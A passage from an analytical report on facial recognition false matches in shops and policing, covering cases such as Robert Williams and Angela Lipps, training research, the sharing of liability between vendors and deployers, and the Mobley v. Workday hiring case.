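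In August 2026 two employees at a Sainsbury's in East Dulwich refused to serve Matt Arnold, a comedian, and asked him to leave. Managers apologised the next day and said the store's facial recognition system had misidentified him, according to Monitor's *Samodejno prepoznavanje obrazov kupca v veleblagovnici po krivem obtožilo tatvine* (2026). But the supermarket said the alert was correct and an employee had mishandled it, according to Sostav.ru's *Британский магазин приостановил ИИ-распознавание лиц после обвинения покупателя в краже* (2026). The store suspended the system, but Neerman's *Sainsbury's sticks with facial recognition despite "false shoplifter" controversy* (2026) reports that the chain was continuing its rollout.

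Either account of Arnold's case could be true, and he cannot tell which without seeing the alert. Facewatch and Sainsbury's both have an interest in blaming staff, because doing so protects Facewatch's product and Sainsbury's plan to expand the system. SC Media's *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026) describes that plan, which would extend the system from about 55 stores to as many as 200 by the end of 2026. Staff error may still be the right explanation, and in Rajah's case it is quite plausible. The companies could support it by showing the customer the time of the alert and the similarity score, and by letting an outsider compare the pictures.

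The cause also determines the remedy. After a false positive, the shop should report the error to the developer and review the listed photograph. If the entry itself is false, somebody must delete it everywhere it appears. If staff approached the wrong person, there may be nothing to delete, and the shop has to correct its own procedures.

### Who should do each job?

Foodstuffs stores keep their own lists and can do almost everything themselves. When a list is shared, the work is best divided according to who has the evidence.

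| Job | Store with its own list | Shops with a shared list |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | Two employees check the match | The vendor checks the accusation and the faces; shop staff check the person in front of them |
| Explain | The store | The shop that acted, using the vendor's record of the alert |
| Correct the list | The store, with head office auditing | The vendor, for every shop at once |
| Warn others | Seldom necessary | The vendor tells every shop and police force that received the entry |
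| Compensate | The store | The shop that acted pays first and may then claim from the vendor or the shop that made the entry |

The shop should explain false matches because it can do so immediately. A manager can look at the alert, see that the faces differ and apologise before the customer leaves. The manager should not show the customer the listed person's photograph, since that person has privacy rights too, but can say what kind of mistake occurred.

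Only the vendor can properly correct a shared list. Facewatch could suspend an entry while it investigates a dispute. Retailers might object that thieves would dispute their entries to get back into shops. A short suspension limits that risk, and a shop with good evidence could have the entry restored within days. Entries for serious violence might need different treatment, such as alerting staff and instructing them to keep their distance and not confront anyone.

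Warnings have become more important because Facewatch now passes information to the police. It announced in July 2026 that it would alert officers in an average of four seconds when the "worst offenders" triggered a match. That leaves shop staff almost no time to compare faces, so Facewatch would have to check the match itself. A mistake could contribute to a wrongful arrest. In October it began testing a service that compiles incident reports, CCTV and witness statements into police case files. It has declined to say which forces take part, according to SmarterArticles. If Long's entry had gone into such a file, deleting it from Facewatch's server would not have removed the police copy, and he would not have known which force to ask. UK data protection law already requires a controller to tell recipients about a correction unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Facewatch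 would struggle to rely on that exception because it knows where it sent each file.

Sainsbury's offered Rajah a £75 voucher, three times what B&M offered Long. A voucher is also an odd remedy, because people have to return to the shop that humiliated them to use it, and Long has not been back. A fixed cash payment would be simple and fairly cheap. If Foodstuffs had paid NZ$1,000 to each of the nine people its staff wrongly approached, it would have spent NZ$9,000, or NZ$360 per store. Accepting the payment should not prevent someone from suing over more serious harm. But having to pay would give managers a reason to deny mistakes, so the shop should not have the final say on whether it made one.

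### A single contact point, joint responsibility or the vendor?

The shop and the vendor could set up a single contact point for complaints from the accused. This would have spared Rajah and Clayton from having to work out which company had made the mistake. It works only if the people who answer can see the alert, suspend an entry and get replies from both companies. Clayton had a telephone number, but it led to a recording. The contact point also needs deadlines, such as those the FTC's order set for Rite Aid's replies to complaints.

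Companies that together decide why and how to use personal data are joint controllers under the UK GDPR, Britain's data protection law. Accused people can exercise their rights against any of them. The companies may name a contact point, but they cannot use it to turn people away. In practice, though, each company can insist that the other has the evidence. According to Local Government Lawyer, the ICO expects organisations to make clear who is a controller, a joint controller or a processor, which handles data on another's behalf. This helps regulators, but a shopper who has been refused entry shouldn't need to know the difference.

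Giving the vendor sole responsibility has some advantages when shops share a list. One company can apply the same standard of evidence everywhere, and it can notice a shop that makes too many false entries and cut it off. A corner shop may be glad to leave complaints to specialists. But Facewatch does not employ the shops' staff and cannot discipline them. If it answered for everything, shops would have less reason to take care, because Facewatch would deal with the people they threw out. The arrangement would fit New Zealand badly because Vix Vizion, the developer there, would need access to far more shoppers' faces before it could answer for the stores' decisions.

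The best combination is to give accused people a contact point at the shop and make the shop and vendor jointly responsible. The shop should have to accept every complaint about its staff's actions, even if it suspects the vendor is at fault, and the vendor should have to supply the alert record and correct the list within a fixed time. A small shop could pay Facewatch to run the complaints desk, but the shop would still be responsible if the desk failed.

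Some disputes will remain, since a company that investigates its own accusation may reach the wrong answer. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner takes complaints from shoppers who cannot settle the matter with the business. But a regulator can be slow. Long's case took nine months, even though there was video of him paying for the packet of cat treats. Retailers that use a shared list could pay for an independent adjudicator with access to the alert, the original accusation and the CCTV, who could decide a case like his in days.

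## Who should train the people who act on a match, and does training work?

How police respond to a match matters more than how shop staff do. A shop can apologise to a wrongly accused customer within minutes, but someone wrongly accused by police may spend months in jail before anyone looks at the evidence again. American police have had written warnings about bad matches for years, and several departments still arrested innocent people.

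### Robert Williams and the photo lineup

In 2018 a man stole from a Shinola watch shop in Detroit. Police ran facial recognition on an image from the shop's security video, and the software returned Robert Williams's driving licence photo, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Officers arrested Williams in January 2020. He says the image was blurry and that police held him for thirty hours, according to the lawsuit summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

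Before the arrest, police showed six photographs, including Williams's, to a Shinola employee, who chose him. The employee was not present for the theft and knew the thief only from the video, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. The lineup therefore repeated the comparison the software had already made. Williams also alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit*, a case page by the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented him.

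A lineup is weak confirmation of a match even when the witness saw the crime. The software chooses people because they look like the suspect, while police choose the other photographs, called fillers, to be only broadly similar. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* calls the result "a rigged lineup". The effect is easy to work out. Let *a* be the chance that the witness picks the suspect if he is guilty, and *b* the chance that the witness picks him if he is innocent. Then

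odds of guilt after the lineup = odds before × *a* / *b*.

Suppose the match means a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect from a lineup 60% of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt to 86%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom they pick 50% of the time, a pick raises it only to 55%. The lineup is still evidence, but a detective who treats it as independent confirmation of the match will be far too confident.

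In a 2024 letter to the state police, the ACLU of Maryland listed six people whom police arrested after a false match and then a mistaken identification by a human. Three, including Williams, were in Michigan, and the others were in New Jersey, Texas and Maryland.

### Why the warnings failed

The detective responsible for Williams's arrest had a written warning that a search result was "NOT TO BE CONSIDERED A POSITIVE IDENTIFICATION" and that police had to investigate further. The New Jersey officer who had Nijeer Parks arrested had received a blunter one: "INVESTIGATIVE LEAD, NOT PROBABLE CAUSE TO MAKE AN ARREST." The ACLU of Maryland found both warnings in court exhibits and says police had received similar warnings in most of the known cases.

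Detroit also had a policy, which took effect in September 2019 after its police had used facial recognition for nearly two years without one. It said that a match could never be the sole basis for an arrest, and officers who broke the policy could lose their jobs. Even so, in February 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking and robbery. The only step they took beyond the match was a photo lineup. According to the ACLU of Maryland, video and witness interviews would easily have established that the offender was not visibly pregnant.

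The rule failed because it did not define what else an officer needed. After a lineup, a detective could argue that the match was no longer the sole basis. The same gap may exist in Maryland, where a 2024 law requires "additional, independently obtained evidence" to support a match. The ACLU of Maryland wrote its letter to persuade the state police to specify that a lineup does not count as such evidence.

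These cases show that a warning on every report is not enough, but they can't tell us how often warnings work, because a detective who follows one and drops a bad lead does not end up in a lawsuit.

### Can people learn to catch a false match?

Experiments suggest that most people are not good at comparing strangers' faces, so a warning alone may not be enough for officers and shop staff.

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White and colleagues, 2015) tested people on software that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants saw a photograph and a list of similar faces that the software had found in a large passport database, and decided whether any of the faces belonged to the same person. They made errors on more than half of the trials when the photograph showed an adult and more than 60% when it showed a child. Passport officers who used the system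 daily did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did better than both groups by about 20 percentage points.

Daily practice evidently did little to improve the officers' accuracy, perhaps because they seldom found out whether they had been right. The examiners' better results could come from their much longer training, but their employers may also have chosen people with a talent for faces. A shop employee has an easier task than White's participants, since an alert identifies one person and the customer is standing there. The error rates therefore don't apply to shops, but they are relevant to police who search large databases for a face in a photograph.

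Ordinary courses in comparing faces have a poor record. Towler and colleagues (2019), in *Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?*, tested people before and after real courses. Courses of an hour or half a day did not make novices more accurate, and three-day courses produced small gains at best. Yet 93% of trainees thought they had improved. Rite Aid's one to two hours of training would probably have made its employees little better at comparing faces, even if they had all attended and the course had covered that skill. A course that raises confidence without raising accuracy could even make employees more likely to approach the wrong person.

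Knowing what the software decided also changes how people judge a pair of faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked volunteers to rate the similarity of two faces, some after seeing a label that gave an earlier decision of "same" or "different". The label shifted their ratings by about one step on the scale, whether they believed a computer or a human had made the decision. It didn't make them worse at distinguishing matching from non-matching pairs, but after a "same" label they accepted less resemblance as a match. An employee who receives an alert has always been told that the software found a match before judging the faces.

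Carragher and Hancock, in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, found that people helped by a highly accurate system matched faces better than they did alone but worse than the system did by itself, partly because they overruled its correct decisions.

So a human checker is most useful for noticing facts that the software cannot detect. The thief may have been much shorter than the suspect, or the suspect may have been in another state. In several wrongful arrests, police had such facts or could easily have found them. Detroit police also wrongly arrested Michael Oliver, who had tattoos all over his arms that the man in the picture lacked. Noticing that takes no special skill with faces, but someone has to be required to look.

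### What Detroit agreed to change

Williams settled his case in June 2024. Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and admitted no liability. The new police rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024).

| Step | Policy from 2019 | Rules from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a match | An analyst and a supervisor | Two examiners and a supervisor |
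| Holding a photo lineup | No stated need for other evidence | A supervisor must first confirm reliable, independent evidence against the suspect |
| Making an arrest | Not on a match alone | Not on a match alone, nor on a match plus a lineup |
| Approving the arrest | No special approval | Written approval from two commanding officers |

The rules also change the lineup. The witness must have seen the offender in person, which would have excluded the Shinola employee. An investigator who does not know which person is the suspect must show the photographs one at a time, and nobody may mention facial recognition. Police may not use the photograph that the search returned, but this rule achieves little by itself, since a different photograph of a lookalike would still resemble the offender. The requirement for independent evidence is much more effective, because it keeps most innocent lookalikes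 out of lineups.

Each match now comes with a report to help the detective check it. The report shows the image that police searched, before and after any editing, and lists features that make the image less reliable, such as poor light or a turned head. It also gives the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the search returned only one, the detective has reason to doubt the match. The report also warns, as Grother does, that every result is false when the offender has no photograph in the database.

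All officers must learn the new rules as part of their annual training. Detectives and supervisors in precinct units that use facial recognition had a year to complete a fuller course. It covers how a search works, which databases it uses, how image quality affects it, and studies finding lower accuracy for people with darker skin. Trained examiners who know the systems used by the city and state police must teach it. The agreement sets no minimum length and does not require officers to pass a test, so the department can comply without checking what they learned. The agreement does not rely on detectives becoming good at matching faces, which is an advantage given the results of the experiments.

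Until June 2028, the court can enforce the agreement and the city may not weaken the new protections. A breach of the facial recognition policy counts as major misconduct, punishable by dismissal.

### What happened afterwards

Detroit police ran about 100 facial recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to BridgeDetroit. The department credits the new rules for the decline. Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, whereas 60% of the 115 requests in 2020 produced a possible match.

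This is the best available evidence that binding rules change what police do, but it is weaker evidence that they make each search safer. If one search in 100 led to a wrongful arrest, the 37 searches of 2024 and 2025 would have a 69% chance of producing none, with or without better rules. Still, running fewer searches puts fewer innocent people at risk.

The department can't say how many more crimes have gone unsolved, because it has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction. It also can't show that the technology was worth the $2.4 million it spent before 2022.

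The agreement also required an audit, within 180 days, of every arrest and warrant that followed a facial recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. If the only evidence was a match, or a match and a lineup, police had to notify the prosecutor. The audit might have shown whether the cases of Williams, Oliver and Woodruff were rare exceptions. In spring 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. Without the findings, nobody outside the department can tell how often Detroit police relied on a lineup alone to confirm a match.

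### Angela Lipps and the wrong photograph

Detroit's rules depend on the department knowing what its own examiners did. But in North Dakota, police in one city acted on a search that police in another had run.

Bank cameras in the Fargo area filmed a woman using a fake ID to commit fraud. Police in West Fargo used Clearview AI, the company whose face database Canadian regulators had found unlawful, to search for the photograph on the ID. The software pointed to a social media picture of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. West Fargo police shared the result with police in neighbouring Fargo, who had similar cases.

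Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his detectives "assumed wrongly" that West Fargo had also submitted the surveillance pictures, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*. A fake ID can carry anyone's photograph, so even a correct match to the photo on the card would not have shown that Lipps was the woman in the bank. Lipps's lawsuit says her build, facial features and tattoos differed from that woman's, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

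West Fargo police knew which picture the software had searched, and they made no arrest. The department told MPR News that its detectives did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. The other department obtained a warrant after misunderstanding the search.

Officers arrested Lipps in July 2025. She spent several months in a Tennessee jail, where the authorities were also dealing with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, and then went to North Dakota. She could not pay the $100,000 bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve, after she and her lawyer produced bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the crimes. A detective could have asked for those records in the summer. By the time the charges were dropped, she says, she had lost her home and car.

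In March 2026 Fargo police at first said they had used the right safeguards. A week later Zibolski acknowledged mistakes and apologised for any damage to the community's trust. He did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still active. He promised training on interpreting facial recognition results and temporarily banned the use of results from other police departments.

The ban would have prevented this arrest, but it is a blunt rule. Fargo has no facial recognition software and relies on state and federal databases, so its detectives could still misunderstand someone else's search. A report like Detroit's would address the problem more directly. A detective who saw a photograph from an ID card in it would have known at once that nobody had searched the bank footage.

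Lipps sued Fargo and one of its detectives, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. She alleges that the city failed to train and supervise its officers in using facial recognition. She does not accuse Heck of running the search himself, so the training she says he lacked is in how to interpret someone else's result. Fargo denies all her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026). The denial seems at odds with Zibolski's statement, although a bad investigation isn't necessarily unlawful.

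### How many wrongful arrests?

The ACLU knew of at least seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States when its Maryland branch wrote its 2024 letter. By spring 2026 it had counted at least 14. The count includes only cases that have become public, and many defendants may never learn that police used the technology. New Jersey requires police to tell them, but many states do not. The Legal Aid Society, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, says it has seen seven such arrests in New York City alone in five years.

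In one of the New York cases, police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over an incident of public lewdness. He is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says the man they wanted was 5 feet 6 inches. He spent two days in custody. A city watchdog reported in November 2026 that the New York police had gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping for facial recognition, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* (2026). The police say they are reviewing the report.

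Another recent case still rests on allegations. Robert Dillon sued three Florida law enforcement agencies and two officers in June 2026, and ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* gives his account. Police arrested him in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. They had run a face search on a grainy image, then put him in a photo lineup. He says the warrant application left out that the suspect was a regular at the restaurant, that Dillon had told police he had never been to the city, and that a search of number-plate cameras had found no trace of his car nearby.

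If Dillon is right, officers already had the independent evidence that Detroit's rules demand, and it pointed to his innocence. More training in facial recognition would not have fixed that, but a rule requiring detectives to disclose evidence against the match might have, if they obeyed it. Dillon is seeking policy changes as well as damages.

These counts can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many arrests followed a facial recognition search. On their own, they are also weak evidence about race, since police may search for some groups more often than others. In 2020, for example, all but four of the unidentified people in Detroit's search requests were Black.

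### What the developer must supply and the deployer must teach

The developer has to supply the technical part of the training because a police department cannot write it alone. This part includes how the software produces a candidate list, what a score means, which images are too poor to search, and whom the software most often misidentifies. Detroit's trainers, for example, must explain the standards the system uses to identify possible matches, which they can do only if someone has explained those standards to them.

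This information should appear on the search result as well as in a training course. An officer may not run a search until months after the training, and in Fargo the officers who acted on the match had not run the search themselves. The developer can make the software print the searched image on every result and block the export of a name without it. Any department that receives the match then also receives the image, even if it has never dealt with the developer.

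The deployer has to teach its employees what they may do. A software company doesn't know what counts as probable cause in Michigan or when a shop allows its guards to confront a customer. Only the deployer can tell staff whom to consult and assure them that it won't punish them for letting a suspect go. That assurance matters in a police department under pressure to solve a case and in a retail chain that tells guards to add as many faces as possible to its system.

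The deployer should also test its staff, since the experiments found that trainees misjudge their own improvement. It could occasionally add a pair of photos it knows show two different people to the alerts that staff review, without sending anyone to confront a customer. It would then learn how often each employee accepts a false match, and the employee would get feedback that daily work rarely provides. The developer could build this feature into the product. The deployer could move employees who perform badly to other work, which may reduce errors more than another course would.

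When one organisation passes a match to another, both need training. The sender should state what it searched and what it did not check. The recipient should be able to explain the search before acting on the match, and should call the sender if it can't. Either step would have taken the Fargo detectives a few minutes at most.

### Why a rule can do more than a warning

An officer who is warned to be cautious but already believes in a match may feel cautious enough, and other people can't easily tell whether the officer heeded the warning. A supervisor can much more easily check whether a file contains independent evidence. If it contains only a match and a lineup, the supervisor has to refuse the arrest, however convincing the two photographs look side by side.

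Detroit's 2019 policy was also a rule, and it threatened dismissal, but it did not protect Woodruff. The 2024 version explicitly treats a lineup as insufficient and requires people outside the investigation to approve the next step. Rite Aid's rule on recording alerts required no such approval, so employees could ignore it and carry on.

A strict rule will sometimes let real offenders go, which police may also raise as an objection. This can happen when the software and a good witness both correctly identify a man but no other evidence exists. Detectives can still pursue him, but they must look for phone records, DNA or something else before making an arrest. Lifting the ban on relying on a lineup would help them little when the software has found a lookalike, because a lineup can then hardly separate the guilty from the innocent.

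Detectives can also follow the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Detroit's form lists possible kinds of further evidence, including fingerprints, DNA and witness statements, but it also has three boxes marked "Other", where a determined detective could write something worthless. The department therefore has to attach the report on the match to any warrant request and, if the case leads to charges, send it to the prosecutor. A defence lawyer may eventually see it too.

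## Who should pay when both parties could have prevented the harm?

Either better software or better police work might have prevented Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit. When two organisations could each have prevented a harm, the law has to settle whom the injured person can collect from and who ultimately bears the loss. The answers can differ, because an organisation that pays the victim may be able to recover some of the money from the other.

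### Four arguments about who should pay

The best-known argument comes from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, whose book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) founded much of the economics of accident law. It has three premises:

1. The law should minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them.
2. A company that must pay for a harm will take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.
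3. One company can prevent the harm more cheaply than the other.

If all three premises are true, the law should make that company, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay. The third premise causes the most trouble, because sometimes the best result requires both companies to act, and a rule that makes one pay gives the other no reason to do anything. Courts also seldom know what each precaution would have cost. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff replied in 1972 that a court need only decide which party is better placed to compare the costs and act on the comparison. A developer with thousands of customers is usually better placed to do this than a corner shop.

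The first premise also has the odd implication that a shopper would bear the loss herself if staying at home were the cheapest way to avoid a false match. Calabresi avoided this result by treating justice as a separate constraint on any scheme to cut costs.

Another approach is to make the party in control pay. People should answer for their own decisions, and shop staff decide whether to throw somebody out. Courts can also find out who set a match threshold much more easily than they can estimate what a better algorithm would have cost. But companies can rearrange control to escape liability. A vendor could add a threshold dial to its product, sell the product to a shopkeeper who has no idea what a score of 93 means, and then blame the shopkeeper for the setting. Control is a good reason for liability only if the party also had the information to use it well.

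A third argument is that vendors and shops profit from scanning people who gain nothing from a false match, so it is unfair for those people to bear the losses. This is a good reason to compensate the victim even when both companies were careful. It helps little in deciding which company should pay, because both profit, and the one that profits more may be less able to prevent the harm. The argument also does not apply to police forces, since they make no profit.

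The remaining argument is that the injured person should be able to collect the full loss from whichever company can pay. She chose neither company and cannot tell which of them made the mistake, while the companies chose each other, hold the records and can work out their shares later. The drawback is that a company only slightly at fault may have to cover the whole loss. One reply is that it could have chosen a richer partner or insisted on insurance, which is convincing for a large company like Sainsbury's but much less so for a corner shop.

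### An invented example

Suppose a vendor supplies 100 shops with facial recognition. Each year the system raises 1,000 false alerts, and each one leads staff to approach the wrong person and do $500 of harm. The vendor could halve the false alerts by spending $30,000 a year on better software. The shops could spend $150,000 a year between them on a second employee to check each alert, which would prevent 80% of whatever harm remained. All these figures are invented. The yearly totals are:

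- neither precaution: 1,000 × $500 = $500,000;
- the vendor's fix alone: $30,000 + 500 × $500 = $280,000;
- the shops' check alone: $150,000 + 200 × $500 = $250,000;
- both: $180,000 + 100 × $500 = $230,000.

The cheapest avoider is hard to identify here. Used alone, the vendor's fix costs $60 for each wrong approach it prevents, and the shops' check costs $187.50, so the vendor is the cheaper avoider by that measure. The best result needs both, but if only one party will act, it is better for the shops to do so because their check prevents more harm.

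| Who pays for the harm | What the companies do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nothing | $500,000 |
| The vendor | The vendor makes the fix | $280,000 |
| The shops | The shops check alerts | $250,000 |
| Each side pays half | One side acts and the other does not | $250,000 or $280,000 |
| Whoever was at fault | Both act | $230,000 |
| The shops, with a claim against the vendor if it was at fault | Both act | $230,000 |

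Splitting the cost of the harm equally works badly, even though it sounds fair, because each side leaves prevention to the other. If the shops already check alerts, the vendor's fix prevents only another $50,000 of harm. The vendor's half of that is $25,000, which is less than the fix costs. If the vendor has already made the fix, checking alerts saves the shops $100,000 but costs them $150,000.

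No other fixed split does better. If the vendor bears a share *s* of the harm, it will add its fix to the shops' check only if 50,000*s* is more than 30,000, so *s* must exceed 60%. The shops will add their check to the vendor's fix only if 200,000(1 − *s*) is more than 150,000, so *s* must be below 25%.

A fault rule avoids this problem because a company's share depends on what it did. Suppose a court finds a company at fault if it skipped a precaution that would have prevented more harm than it cost, given that the other side did its part. A vendor that skips the fix then saves $30,000 but pays $100,000 for the 200 wrong approaches that get past the shops' check. Shops that skip the check save $150,000 but pay $250,000. Both sides therefore take their precautions. But the victims of the 100 wrong approaches that remain get nothing, because nobody is at fault. The rule in the bottom row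 solves this by making the shops pay every victim and letting the shops claim from the vendor if it skipped the fix.

All these results assume that everyone who suffers harm makes a claim. If only one in ten does, a vendor that is liable for everything won't pay for the fix, because it would save just $25,000. Shops liable for everything won't pay for the check either, because it costs $150,000 and would save them $40,000. Few people will sue over $500, so lawsuits give companies much more reason to prevent wrongful arrests than to prevent embarrassing scenes in supermarkets. Regulators' rules and fixed payments matter more for those scenes.

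### When a contract repairs a bad rule

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that when bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the efficient result whichever of them is liable. If the vendor must pay for all the harm, it will make the fix and still owe $250,000. The shops' check would cut that by $200,000 and costs $150,000, so the vendor could pay the shops $175,000 to do it and both would gain. If the shops must pay for the harm instead, they could buy the fix from the vendor for $40,000 and save $50,000.

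Even small costs could easily prevent the second bargain, because it gains only $20,000 a year, or $200 per shop, and a short conversation with a lawyer could use that up. No single shop would pay $30,000 for a fix that saves it $500. The vendor could avoid these problems by selling everyone the improved version for an extra $400 a year, with no negotiation. But shops would need some reason to believe that the new version was better, such as an independent test.

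The problem with the first bargain is that the vendor would be paying for careful work in 100 shops by employees it does not supervise. Rite Aid's own staff skipped about two thirds of the outcomes they were supposed to record. The vendor would have to inspect the logs or slip in test alerts, which would add to the cost.

If the rule makes neither the vendor nor the shops pay for the harm, no contract between them can fix it, because neither would gain from reducing the harm. The shoppers would have to pay for the precautions themselves, and they don't know in advance which of them the system will misidentify.

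### Disclaimers, indemnities and bargaining power

A disclaimer is a seller's refusal to promise something or to accept responsibility for it. An indemnity is one company's promise to reimburse another for certain losses, such as the cost of lawsuits. Contracts often also cap what a vendor can owe its customer. A shopper who has signed nothing can generally still sue either company, so these terms mostly determine which company bears the loss.

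Contract terms can still change how careful the companies are. Both sides took precautions under the fault rule, but if the vendor's standard terms require the shops to reimburse it for whatever it has to pay, the vendor no longer has any reason to spend $30,000 on the fix. The shops then pay $150,000 for their check and $100,000 for the remaining harm. The clause costs them $100,000 a year and saves the vendor $30,000.

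Even a monopolist vendor should not want this clause if its customers understand it. The vendor could drop the clause, make the fix and charge the shops another $60,000, which would leave it $30,000 better off and the shops $40,000 better off. Bargaining power lets a vendor take a larger share of that gain, but it doesn't explain why a vendor would forgo it. Bad clauses probably survive because buyers don't know how many false alerts to expect or that a fix exists. Rite Aid, for example, accepted its first vendor's disclaimer without asking for test results. Giving buyers these results would weaken many bad clauses without a ban, although shops that can't interpret them may still need a ban.

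In *Algorithm as Agent*, an essay on AI hiring software, Chang (2026) is more optimistic about contracts. He argues that the law should place liability on whoever actually makes the decision, and that companies can then shift the cost through indemnities, as the software company Workday does with its more than 10,000 customers. This seems right for large employers with lawyers, but not for small businesses that accept standard terms without negotiating.

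An indemnity protects a business only up to the amount the company giving it can pay. A large retailer can ask a start-up to cover every claim, but a start-up with $50,000 in the bank and no insurance could not pay a large one.

### If one company is bankrupt

Under comparative fault, each party pays for harm in proportion to its fault. Under joint and several liability, the injured person may recover the whole loss from any responsible party. The difference matters most when one of the responsible parties has no money.

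In another invented case, a false match costs a man $20,000. A court finds the vendor 70% at fault and the shop 30%, and the vendor is bankrupt. Under comparative fault, the man gets $6,000 from the shop and loses the other $14,000. Under joint and several liability, the shop pays him the full $20,000 and has a claim for $14,000 against the vendor, which cannot pay it.

Neither result is fair to everyone, but the shop, unlike the man, chose the vendor and could have asked about its insurance before buying. Joint and several liability gives the shop a reason to ask, whereas comparative fault leaves its customers with the risk of its choice. Joint and several liability is harsher when the shop was barely at fault. A compromise would be to apply it only to parties above some minimum share of the fault, perhaps 25%, though the companies would then fight over shares close to the threshold.

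The business that deploys a product may be the one that cannot pay, although people often imagine a fragile start-up selling to a rich customer. Rite Aid, for example, was the retailer, and it went bankrupt twice. A shopper with a claim against Rite Aid and its vendor might then have needed to collect from the vendor, which would have owed only its own share under comparative fault. Joint and several liability would have let the shopper collect the full amount from the vendor, and would also have given the vendor a reason to care how Rite Aid used its product.

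The two rules can work together. The injured person collects full compensation from one company, and the companies then divide the loss by fault. This keeps most of the incentives from the earlier example as long as both companies can pay.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

American courts have so far said little about when the developer of an AI system must pay for its customers' decisions. The most important case concerns hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

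US law bans discrimination by employers and by "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She was deciding only whether Mobley's case against the vendor Workday could go ahead, so she had to assume his factual allegations were true. She dismissed his claim that Workday discriminated intentionally but allowed the claim that its tools had an unjustified effect on some groups.

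Lin was worried about a gap in liability. She asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that designs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling employers. The lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer would require the employer to know about the screening. It therefore appeared that nobody would be liable if the vendor wasn't.

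The ruling does not cover every software company. If an employer sorts applicants by birthday in a spreadsheet and rejects everyone over 40, Lin wrote, the maker of the spreadsheet is not an agent, because its program takes no part in the choice. Cases are harder when software recommends and a recruiter decides. Chang would look at what recruiters actually do. If they almost never overrule the recommendation, the vendor has in effect made the decision. By that standard, Foodstuffs North Island's vendor would have a good defence, since staff declined to confirm 31% of alerts. Employment law does not govern shoplifting alerts, but a court could use the same reasoning.

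The test also gives vendors an incentive to keep recruiters involved, but this helps applicants only if recruiters have time to think. If a vendor advertises how many hours its product saves, that claim may be used against it in court.

On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. She found that attorney-client privilege protected it because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. This is awkward for any system that relies on vendors to share their tests, because a company usually loses the privilege if it shows the material to outsiders. Workday might have had to give up its protection in court to reassure its customers.

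On 22 June Lin let claims under California's employment law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability depends on its customers' liability, and held that Workday is directly responsible for its own part in their hiring. Applicants therefore don't have to prove a case against each employer first. California had already changed its regulations in October 2025 so that anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions, including through automated systems, counts as an agent.

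The case is still far from a verdict. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over sue together, a step that had to clear a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). More than 15,000 have joined. In July 2026 Workday lost a bid to appeal before the case ends, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). On 10 November Workday asked Lin to stop the older applicants from suing together and to refuse wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

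In its filings, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It says its customers switch on and configure the disputed features themselves, and that plaintiffs reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of those features as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison does little to undermine the plaintiffs' account of what caused their rejections, because people who join a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, whatever software the employer used. It would be better to compare success rates for all applicants. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

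### Europe's new product liability rules

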